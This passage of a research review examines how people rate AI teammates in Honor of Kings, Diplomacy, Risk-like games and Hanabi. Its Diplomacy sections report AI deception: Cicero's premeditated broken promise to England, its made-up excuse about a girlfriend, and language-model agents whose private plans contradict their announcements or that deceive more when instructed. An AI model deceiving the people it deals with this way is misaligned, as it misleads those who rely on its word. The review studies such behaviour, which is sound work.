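The game's operator recruited 30 players with more than three years' experience. Half ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches as the only human on a team with four agents of the same type, without knowing which type. The top 1% group also played matches with two or three humans on the team. The opponents were always agents that ignored commands. Players earned $5 per match, plus $2 for a win. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to those of strong human players.

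After each match, the players answered three questions on a scale from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Perfect"). The table gives the mean scores and, in the last two rows, the win rates with one human on the team.

| Question or result | Players | Ignores commands | Random | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you think the agent teammates respond reasonably to your commands?" | Top 30% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
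| | Top 1% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| "Do you think the commands sent by the agent teammates are reasonable?" | Top 30% | – | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| | Top 1% | – | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| "What is your overall preference for the agent teammates collaborating with you?" | Top 30% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| | Top 1% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Win rate | Top 30% | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| | Top 1% | 42% | 28% | 54% |

In the Overcooked chat study, the partners ranked in the same order on every question, but in this study the order depended on the question. Players rated the random agent slightly more responsive than the agent that ignored them, yet liked it far less overall. This is good evidence that they were not simply giving each agent one general rating. Gao and colleagues conclude that players care about collaboration, but less than about winning. That may be right, but the random agent also sent bad commands and dropped what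 it was doing to follow other commands, which would annoy a player even in a match they won. Comparing ratings from won and lost matches would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only averages.

There is some evidence from elsewhere that game results affect ratings. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won with an AI teammate gave it an average trust score of 3.36, while those who lost or drew gave it 2.44. But the study had only 21 games, and by a rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

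The agent that ignored commands received 2.2 and 2.3 for its responses, although a 1 on the scale meant "No response, or totally unreasonable". It probably went to the commanded place fairly often because it was already heading there. A player sees only where a teammate goes and can't easily tell whether it was following the command.

The win rates are less certain than the ratings. If the three agents had equal shares of the matches, each played about 100 with each group. If the matches were also independent, the selective agent's lead over the one that ignored commands would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the top 30% group and 9% for the top 1% group.

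### The comparison with human teammates

The 2023 study's comparison with humans comes from response rates, the share of commands that the receiver followed. Participants did not rate human teammates. The selective agent followed 73% of the commands from the top 1% group and 61% of those from the top 30% group. The two groups followed 79% and 73% of its commands, respectively, but only 36% and 41% of the random agent's.

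These figures resemble a revealed preference, because a player who follows a bad command can lose the match. They agree with the ratings, which makes both more convincing. But they have the same weakness as the ratings of responses. A sensible command often directs a player to where a good player would have gone anyway, so a high response rate doesn't show how many decisions the agent changed.

Gao and colleagues report human response rates of 75% for the top 1% group and 72% for the top 30% group. They take the similarity to the selective agent's rates as a sign that the agent values commands much as strong players do. It is unclear what the 72% figure measures, because under the study's design, players in the top 30% group never shared a team with another participant and so had no human teammate's commands to follow. The figure may show how often they carried out their own commands.

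### Rewarding only the help that makes a difference

A very strong agent can be an unpleasant teammate if it takes the monster a player was about to kill or leaves the player to fight alone. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) first asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. The five most popular goals were winning, getting a high MVP score (the game's measure of individual performance), joining team fights, achieving "highlights" such as double kills, and collecting resources. More players voted for a high MVP score than for winning.

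The simplest way to train a helpful agent is to reward it whenever the player achieves one of these goals. But players achieve many of them without help, so the agent is also rewarded when it did nothing useful. In tests where a program played in place of the human, an agent trained this way followed the player for the whole match, and its win rate fell sharply.

The 2024 method subtracts what the player would have achieved anyway. The human gain from taking action *a* in situation *s* is

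Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s)

G is the total reward the player later collects towards their own goals, with later rewards counting for less. E[G | s, a] is the expected total if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and V₀(s) is the expected total with the original agent, before any training in helping. The gain, Δ, is the first expected total minus the second. Suppose a player can expect 3 points with the original agent and 5 if the agent comes to protect them. Protecting them has a gain of 2. If the agent stands nearby and the player still expects 3, the gain is zero.

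A separate network learns Δ̂(s), the average of the positive gains in each situation. Training then favors actions with a high value of

A(s, a) + α [Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s)]

The term A measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior in that situation, judged by the agent's original objective, which is mainly winning. The weight α, set to 2, controls how much the player's goals count. Raising it made the agent more helpful but made it win less often. The researchers used teams of only agents for half of the training so that the new agent would not lose its ability to win. In the other half, a program that imitates strong players took the human's place.

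### What players gained and what it cost

Thirty players, again split between the top 1% and the top 30%, each played 20 matches. Their teammates were either four of these supportive agents or four copies of the original WuKong. The ratings in the last four rows again use a scale of 1 to 5.

| Result or rating | Top 1%, WuKong | Top 1%, supportive | Top 30%, WuKong | Top 30%, supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
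| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Reasonable behavior | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Help with own goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

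With the supportive agent, the top 30% group did better on all four personal goals than the top 1% group did with WuKong. Overall preference rose by more than a point in both groups while the win rate fell, so winning can't explain the higher ratings. Personal success could still have inflated them, since a player who has just had an unusually good match may rate everyone involved generously.

The drop in win rate is less certain than it looks in the table. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches in each column. Across both groups, players won 43% of matches with WuKong and 38.3% with the supportive agent. In a sample this size, that 4.7-point drop could easily be chance, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. Simulated tests with 10,000 matches per agent also showed a small drop, so the supportive agent probably lowers the win rate, but the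 human data are too imprecise to establish by how much.

Participants also lost little money when they lost a match. A win earned them an extra $2, so a 4.7-point drop in win rate cost them about 9 cents a match on average. Players trying to climb the game's rankings might accept only a smaller drop. Gao and colleagues offer a way to adjust this trade-off, in which the agent helps with personal goals only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold and otherwise plays to win. They tested this setting only in simulation.

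For gaming experience and overall preference, the scale described a 3 as "close to teaming up with human teammates". By that measure, the top 1% group found WuKong about as good as human teammates and the supportive agent better. These ratings compare the agents with humans more directly than the response rates do, but they rely on players' memories of human teammates. One player may have been thinking of friends and another of strangers who quit mid-game.

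The top 1% group won more often than the top 30% group and gave higher ratings in every column. The experienced Hanabi players, by contrast, judged their partners more harshly than other players did. The top 30% group had the larger percentage rise in MVP score, 22% compared with 16%, yet rated the supportive agent's help with their goals at only 3.5, halfway between no help and slight help. A player's estimate of how much a partner helped is evidently a poor substitute for the match records.

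The instructions may have widened the gap between the two agents. Before playing, participants read that their teammates would assist them with their individual goals. WuKong was not trained to do this, so it fell short of what the researchers had led participants to expect. Participants then answered questions about this help after every match, which may have added a demand effect.

Participants in this study also never played with the agent trained with the simpler reward, because it won so rarely. The ratings therefore show that players preferred a supportive partner to an indifferent one, but not that they could tell an agent trained with the new method from one trained to be supportive with the simpler reward.

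### When the game's owner runs the study

Few outside groups could have run these experiments. Tencent had the recorded matches, its own champion-level agent, verified skill rankings and the 680 graphics processors used to train the 2023 selector. It also recruited players who knew the game well through the game's operator, so learning the controls could not distort the results as it can in Overcooked.

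The same access creates problems, because Tencent employed the researchers, owned the game and had a commercial interest in popular AI teammates. Tencent's own ethics committee reviewed the 2023 study, although the paper calls the committee a third party. The game's operator chose the participants, and neither paper explains how. People who have played for more than three years tend to like the game already. The researchers planned to use the 2023 agents in the game's teaching mode, but no beginners took part.

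The ratings may still be right, and hiding the agents' identities gives some protection against bias. But an independent group would need Tencent's permission to repeat the experiment in the real game.

A game company can also measure whether people keep playing, which a laboratory usually can't. *Interlopers or Catalysts?* found that adding AI players to an online multiplayer game increased engagement and led people to team up with friends more often. The company had made the AI players less skilled than humans and hard to tell apart from them, and the analysis suggests that people took the resulting successes as signs of their own ability. Their behavior reveals a preference for a game with such AI players, but hardly an informed one. This is also a reason for caution about the supportive agent, because people can be just as enthusiastic about a partner that makes them feel skilled as about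 one that cooperates well with them.

### Language-model teammates in commercial games

*F.A.C.U.L*, also from Tencent, studied a voice-commanded companion in Arena Breakout: Infinite. Players favored the voice-commanded companion and random human teammates about equally for enjoyment and for help with winning, but strongly preferred the companion for casual play. The menu-controlled companion came last on most questions.

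The developers also had players judge individual commands, marking each response with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down during 100 sessions. At least two experienced players then reviewed the rejected responses and supplied the correct actions. Across the resulting 2,550 commands, the system acted correctly 87.2% of the time, with an average delay of about 0.6 seconds. A judgment made seconds after a command depends less on memory and the match's outcome than a rating given after the match. But the reviewers looked only at rejected responses, so any mistake a player missed would count as correct.

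PUBG Ally has had far wider use. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that its developer, KRAFTON, rented internet cafés to collect matches with real players. The public trial ran for two weeks, from June 17 to July 1, 2026, so curiosity about a new feature may account for some of the approval in its player survey. Ubisoft tested its voice-controlled Teammates with a few hundred players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that the company reported no controlled study of the results.

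Controlled evidence comes mainly from smaller experiments. The same survey describes a test of LeagueBot, the voice assistant for League of Legends, in which 33 beginners played both with and without it. They found matches less mentally demanding and less tense with it. In a virtual-reality puzzle game, 24 people tried four levels of assistance, from none to an agent that played by itself. The fully autonomous agent left them the least work, but it reduced their sense of challenge, autonomy and immersion, and they enjoyed the game less.

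## Broken promises, perceived and measured: Cicero in Diplomacy

A player in Honor of Kings can't easily tell whether an agent followed a command or was already heading that way. Promises are easier to check in the board game Diplomacy. Players make them in private messages and then submit written orders, so researchers can compare the two. They did this for Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy in ordinary English. People who played with Cicero marked its messages as lies twice as often as they marked other people's. But when researchers used a program to compare messages with orders, they found that Cicero broke fewer promises than people did.

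### How the game works

Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player wins by capturing 18. Each turn, players negotiate one to one, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Players have good reason to make agreements because one player's unit can support another's attack, but the rules don't enforce those agreements.

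Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two neighbors may both gain by attacking a third, but only one of them can win. Breaking a promise at the right moment may therefore be good play, whereas in the Overcooked chat study a partner that said one thing and did another was a worse partner. The rate of broken promises in Diplomacy measures how far others can rely on a player's word, not how well the player plays.

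Cicero combines a planning system, which chooses moves, with a language model that writes messages to fit them. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in the online league where Meta first tested it. Meta asked the other players only afterwards whether they had suspected a computer.

### Twenty-four games with labels on every message

The league results did not show whether Cicero won through negotiation or through tactics. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. Across all the games, humans filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99, with some people playing more than once. The researchers told everyone in advance that an AI would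 be playing.

Besides playing, participants entered their planned moves before each negotiation, labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and marked every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were AI. With only ten minutes for each turn, they probably made many of these judgments in a hurry.

Cicero wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages the players exchanged. It won 20 of the 24 games, so people were judging the honesty of an opponent that usually beat them. Its messages probably contributed little to these wins. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

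### From a message to a broken commitment

To find and count broken promises, the researchers trained a parser, a program that translates messages into a notation recording who does what to whom, called abstract meaning representation. They trained it on 8,878 utterances from earlier human games that annotators had already translated. About half of these contained nothing about moves. The parser's agreement with the annotators rose from 22.8 to 66.6 on a scale of 100, so it still made many mistakes.

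If the parser finds a promised move *a* in a message, the program looks for it among the sender's final orders *A*:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is

A result of 1 means a broken commitment. Suppose England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees, which counts as a promise. If Germany then orders the fleet to attack England in Norway instead, the promised move is missing from its orders and the result is 1.

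The result is also 1 if Germany changes its mind and moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. The measure therefore counts changes of plan, and even mistyped orders, along with lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues accept this because England may act on a false belief either way.

### Twice the suspicion, fewer broken promises

The table compares the three kinds of judgment. Each percentage is a share of the messages in its row.

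| Sender and receiver | Messages | Receiver marked as a lie | Sender admitted as a lie | Detected broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 14.4% | – | 0.76% |
| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | – | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Receivers marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as people's, although the detector found that Cicero broke promises about half as often as people did with each other.

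The receivers' marks are poor evidence of lying. In messages between humans, senders admitted to 45 lies and receivers marked 162 messages as lies, but only five messages were in both groups. If receivers had marked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three of the admitted lies.

Experts also reviewed 1,868 of the messages that participants received. Participants had marked 289 of them as lies, but the experts agreed about only five. The experts found seven more lies that participants had believed. Participants therefore did somewhat better than chance at spotting lies, but nearly all their accusations were unsupported.

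The senders' own labels have problems too. In a sample of 1,611 messages from humans, experts judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had admitted to only three. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message true and then moved in, though France may have meant it at the time.

Part of the gap between 14.4% and 0.76% comes from what each measure covers. Participants could mark anything they found deceptive, including hedging about an alliance or a false claim about another player. The detector checks only promised moves. When Italy welcomed an alliance with Turkey and then deceived Turkey, the detector flagged nothing because Italy had not named a move.

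### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To test the detector, the researchers had experts check 4,792 messages by hand. The detector flagged 39 messages, of which 20 were real broken commitments, and missed another eight. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 20/28, or 0.71.

Many of the false alarms came from the parser. Italy once promised to retreat from Serbia if another army dislodged it, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. The parser also invented moves when players sent short replies such as "Sure".

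A simple correction removes the false alarms and adds back the missed cases:

true rate ≈ detected rate × precision / recall

For Cicero's messages to humans, this gives 0.76% × 0.51 / 0.71, or about 0.55%. The correction assumes that precision and recall are the same for every sender, so it shrinks all three rates by 28% and can't change how the senders compare.

Equal precision is a questionable assumption. If the detector misreads honest messages equally often for everyone, a larger share of its flags will be wrong for a sender who breaks fewer promises. It may be more reasonable to assume an equal false-alarm rate. The detector wrongly flagged 19 of 4,764 honest messages, so this rate, *f*, is 0.40%. With *d* as the detected rate and *r* as recall, the correction becomes

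true rate = (d − f) / (r − f)

| Sender and receiver | Detected | Corrected, equal precision | Corrected, equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% | 0.88% | 1.16% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 1.10% | 1.60% |

Under the second assumption, humans broke promises to Cicero more than twice as often as Cicero broke promises to them, and promises to each other about three times as often.

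Both versions still assume that the parser handles Cicero's English and human English equally well. If people write more short replies than Cicero does, they will trigger more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of about 0.86% for humans' messages to Cicero, roughly twice the overall rate, would erase that difference. The hand-checked sample could show whether the rates differ, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report the detector's errors by sender.

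The counts are also small. The recall estimate is based on 28 cases, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.85. The detector found 53 broken commitments from Cicero to humans and 63 from humans to Cicero. If every message were independent, a difference in rates that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But messages from the same player and game are related, so the evidence is weaker than that.

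Finally, the rates are shares of all messages, including greetings and gossip, so a player who makes few promises will have a low rate even if they break most of them. Counting promises as well as messages would have solved this problem. The data are good evidence that Cicero was no less reliable than the people it played with, and weaker evidence that it was more reliable.

### Did players distrust Cicero because it was an AI?

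Participants got better at recognizing Cicero as the game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this with the F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and even first-time players reached 0.77.

The final score is less impressive than it looks because Cicero controlled about two-thirds of a typical participant's opponents. Someone who called every opponent an AI would score roughly 0.8, if the score treats Cicero as the category to find. The score may therefore have risen because participants became more willing to answer "AI", as well as because they got better at recognizing it.

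Either way, many participants suspected a particular player of being the AI when they marked a message. A player who believes that a message comes from a machine may trust it less regardless of its content, just as partner labels may have affected ratings in Hanabi. Distrust could also lead a player to suspect a machine, since a message that makes no sense on the current board might look both artificial and dishonest.

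The researchers collected the data needed to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report whether receivers marked Cicero's messages differently depending on whether they thought the sender was a human or an AI. It also doesn't report whether humans mistaken for Cicero received more accusations.

A survey showed the same distrust. Of 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently and 17% agreed that the AI players did. About half disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs", and 14% agreed.

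### Whether people took its advice

Because participants entered their plans before negotiating, the researchers could also measure persuasion. Suppose a player suggests move *a* to another player. The suggestion counts as persuasive if *a* is in the other player's final orders but was not in their initial plan:

Per = 1 if a is in A_final and not in A_intent, and 0 otherwise

For Cicero, the initial plan is the set of moves its planning system chose before it wrote its messages. The persuasion detector had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, and was more precise than the detector for broken commitments.

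Humans and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. Humans persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded humans 10.9%. Some of these successes may be coincidences, because a player can think of a good move without help.

These persuasion rates resemble a revealed preference, like the response rates in Honor of Kings, and they agree with the marks and the survey. People trusted Cicero less in both their words and their actions, even though the orders give little sign that its promises were less reliable. However, Cicero may also have suggested moves that helped the other player less, in which case ignoring it would have been sensible.

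### The case that Cicero is a liar

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reached a very different verdict in *AI Deception*. After searching the records of Meta's original games, they called Cicero "an expert liar". Meta had said that it trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful", and one of its researchers had said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the betrayal.

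They also report that Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to attack each other, and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. In another example, after a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases are compatible with a low rate of broken commitments. Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not estimate how common they were. The detector in the 2024 study found 53 broken commitments from Cicero to humans, or about two per game, and some of those could have been serious betrayals. The two groups also used different standards of comparison, so Cicero can fall well short of Meta's description of it and still keep its word more often than the average human player.

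The detector would also miss some of the deception that Park and colleagues describe, because the girlfriend story contains no move and the promise to England was conditional. Such lies are common among people too. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, sorted the 842 lies that players had admitted to in twelve human games, and only 286 were about moves.

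The 2025 study also tested a more sophisticated lie detector, which uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is. For each proposal, it calculates how much the receiver would gain if the sender kept the promise, how much the receiver would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain from the deception. In a test on 1,000 messages between humans, it flagged 20, of which 19 were lies. But the sample contained 80 lies, and most of those it missed contained no explicit move for it to analyze.

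The dispute about premeditation depends on what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. The order of messages in a transcript can suggest this, but a record of the plan behind each message would be better evidence. The 2024 study logged such plans and used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each plan with the message and the final order would have separated promises that contradicted Cicero's plan when it made them from those it abandoned later.

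### Language models and their promises

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play the full game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four such models play France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises.

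These figures can't be compared with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, because Duffy and colleagues divided by the number of promises, while the Cicero study divided by the number of messages, most of which contained no promise.

Incompetence may also explain part of the result. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while support requires a correctly written order, and language models often got those orders wrong. To check the judge, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times at different settings and found 84% agreement. The judge was therefore fairly consistent, but runs of the same model can share mistakes.

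A newer experiment, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), put people and language models in a simplified version of the conquest game Risk, in which four players negotiate privately and each has a secret objective. Forty people played 82 games, each with one person against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with AI players only. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from the conversations, and a program checked them against later moves.

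| Player | Kept its agreements | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65.4% | not measured |
| Average of six models | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% |

The paper's abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable than the AI agents, which is true for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the average model, where the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The result still points in the same direction as the Cicero study, since the AI agents kept their word at least as often as people did.

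### Reading an agent's private plan

The last column of the table is based on short rationales that each agent wrote for its actions and that the other players never saw. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge, from the rationales and the messages, whether the agent had lied, misled its opponent or hidden its intentions in bad faith. People wrote no rationales, so the researchers could not calculate the same figure for them. The 2024 Diplomacy study came closer to a measure that applies to both people and agents by having people enter their plans and label their own lies.

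Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model but deceived more often. An agent can do both by keeping its promises while misleading others about why it made them. When O'Neill and colleagues instructed the agents to deceive when necessary, the deception rate rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Checking promises against moves would therefore have missed most of the increase in deception. The agents' win rate also rose, from 22.2% to 32.7%.

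Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, built the private plan into the game. In each round, five language-model agents first wrote down in private what they intended to do and what they would announce. They then made their announcements and finally chose their actions. Comparing the three stages gives the premeditation rate:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that already contradicted the private plan / all broken announcements

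The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in a game that rewards matching the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans.

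An earlier experiment by the same group seems to contradict this. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios, and that most models' reasoning usually did not acknowledge the broken promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements rather than letting the models write them, and had asked for only brief reasoning. In the later experiment, the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have encouraged agents to plan a difference between the two.

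How much premeditation researchers find may therefore depend on how they ask the model for its reasoning. The plan a model writes may also not reflect the process that produced its action, so Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation.

### Keeping one's word and cooperating

Even a complete and accurate record of an agent's broken promises would not show whether it was a good partner. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated intentions with their next actions in a survival game and found 44% of the statements dishonest, even when the agents had no permission to lie. This total includes bluffs, in which an agent announces an attack but does not carry it out, an outcome the threatened agent may welcome.

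An apology can be equally hard to interpret. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents that both had just refused to cooperate, let them apologize, and recorded their next choice. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 79% of the time after apologizing and 51% when it had not apologized. Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often after apologizing, 49% of the time compared with 94%. The researchers treat mismatches between apology and action as observable behavior and draw no conclusion about sincerity.

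The clearest example is a game in *When Agents Lie* in which five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any single diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. The Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, almost the best possible result for the group.

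When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude agents, the agents began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They never cooperated, and their payoff stayed at 2 points. Yet the trust ratings they gave each other, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from about 1.3 to about 4.

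## Similar scores, unequal ratings: two studies of Hanabi

Hanabi lacks two complications of Diplomacy. The players share one score, so nobody gains by breaking a promise, and they cannot chat, so a partner's writing can't affect its ratings. Ratings and scores can still diverge. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people clearly preferred a partner that followed hand-written rules to one that had learned the game by playing it, although the scores were too close to tell apart. In 2025, the same group had 241 people play with eight different partners to find which features of an agent predict its ratings.

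### Why hints need interpreting

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing their partner. Together they build one pile per color, in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a pile is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25.

On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A played card joins its pile if it is the next number in that color. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Giving a hint uses one of eight tokens. The player names a color or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. The team regains a token by discarding a card or playing a 5. The game ends when the piles are complete, when the team has lost all three lives, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out.

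Players don't have enough tokens to spell out the color and number of every card, so a hint has to carry more than its literal meaning. Suppose Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is green. Ben now knows the card's color, which *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) calls grounded information. If the two have agreed to name a color only when the card is playable, Ben also knows to play it. If they have no such agreement and Ben plays the card, the team may lose a life.

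*The Convention Gap* (2026) describes three agents from 2017 that handle this in different ways. Outer gives hints that tell the partner something new. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular next move from the human. Full also treats the human's hints as signals of intent, so it will play a card the human has just pointed out if that card might be playable.

Agents like Intentional averaged about 15 points with people, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), while pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17. Averages from online games may be too high, however, because people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes.

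### SmartBot and Other-Play

The rule-based partner in the 2021 study was SmartBot, written by Arthur O'Dwyer. It uses common human conventions and averages 23 points with a copy of itself, the highest score of any rule-based agent at the time.

The learned partner was Other-Play, designed to cooperate with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but a stranger can't know which. If two strangers each choose at random among those nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so both should pull it.

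Other-Play finds such choices by training with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. The agent looks for the strategy π with the highest value of

E[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

φ is a random relabeling, φ(π) is the strategy π with its labels swapped, J is the pair's average score, and E is the average over all relabelings. In Hanabi, the labels are the five colors, which can be arranged in 120 ways. Without this training, one agent used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took it to mean "play your second card". A code like this depends on specific colors, so it stops working when the colors are shuffled.

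Separately trained agents of the older type averaged 2.5 points when paired with each other. Other-Play raised the average to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also practiced predicting which cards were playable. But shuffling the colors does not eliminate every private convention. One of the agents learned that any color hint means "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling doesn't affect because it treats all colors alike.

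Hu and colleagues also tested the best Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club. The members averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They knew the game but were not experts, and the researchers recorded only their scores.

### What twenty-nine players preferred

The 29 participants in the 2021 study played three games with each partner, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which was which. They rated each game on twelve statements before comparing the two partners.

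Participants significantly favored SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and thought it was the better player. They also felt they understood it better and that it understood them better.

The exception was mental workload, on which opinions were split. The comments help explain why. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After it had ignored several hints, one said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." A low workload rating can therefore mean that the partner was easy to play with or that the player had stopped trying.

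The paper's tests show only that the average answer differed from neutral, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner. In the laboratory's account, one participant said the learned agent's play was stressful enough to cause a headache, and another found SmartBot "dumb but workable".

### Were the scores really equal?

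The test comparing the two partners' scores gave p = 0.709, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This does not mean there is a 71% probability that the partners were equal, since a small study of two unequal partners can easily produce the same p-value.

The published extremes allow a rough estimate of how large a difference the study could have missed. For ten participants, the total over three games differed by at least 17 points between the partners. For five of them it differed by at least 28, and for one by 57. These figures suggest that the difference per game had a standard deviation of roughly 6 or 7 points across participants. With 29 people, the standard error of the average difference is then about

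6.5 / √29 ≈ 1.2 points

and the 95% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the observed difference. The online human pairs scored only about 1.3 points more than Hu and colleagues' club members did with Other-Play, so a difference of that size could have gone unnoticed. To show that two partners are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

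Luck with the cards adds to the uncertainty because some decks make a perfect score impossible. Siu and colleagues varied the decks to cover more of the situations that arise in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues had used each deck with both of their agents, which makes a comparison more precise. The gap between their agents' scores was also much larger, at 6.6 points, and 20 people were enough to detect it.

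Individual players' answers are better evidence that scores did not determine preferences. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. When asked which partner they preferred, all three chose the answer that most strongly favored SmartBot.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preferred SmartBot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
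| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

The last row shows the participant with the highest combined total. All four participants earned more with Other-Play, so higher scores with SmartBot can't explain their answers. The paper selected only these four, because they scored well, so they don't show how common this pattern was.

Participants' agreement with "The team is playing well" rose with the score, although the correlation was only about 0.28. Their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score, possibly because participants credited themselves with rescuing the game from a partner whose moves made no sense to them.

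### Why experience mattered

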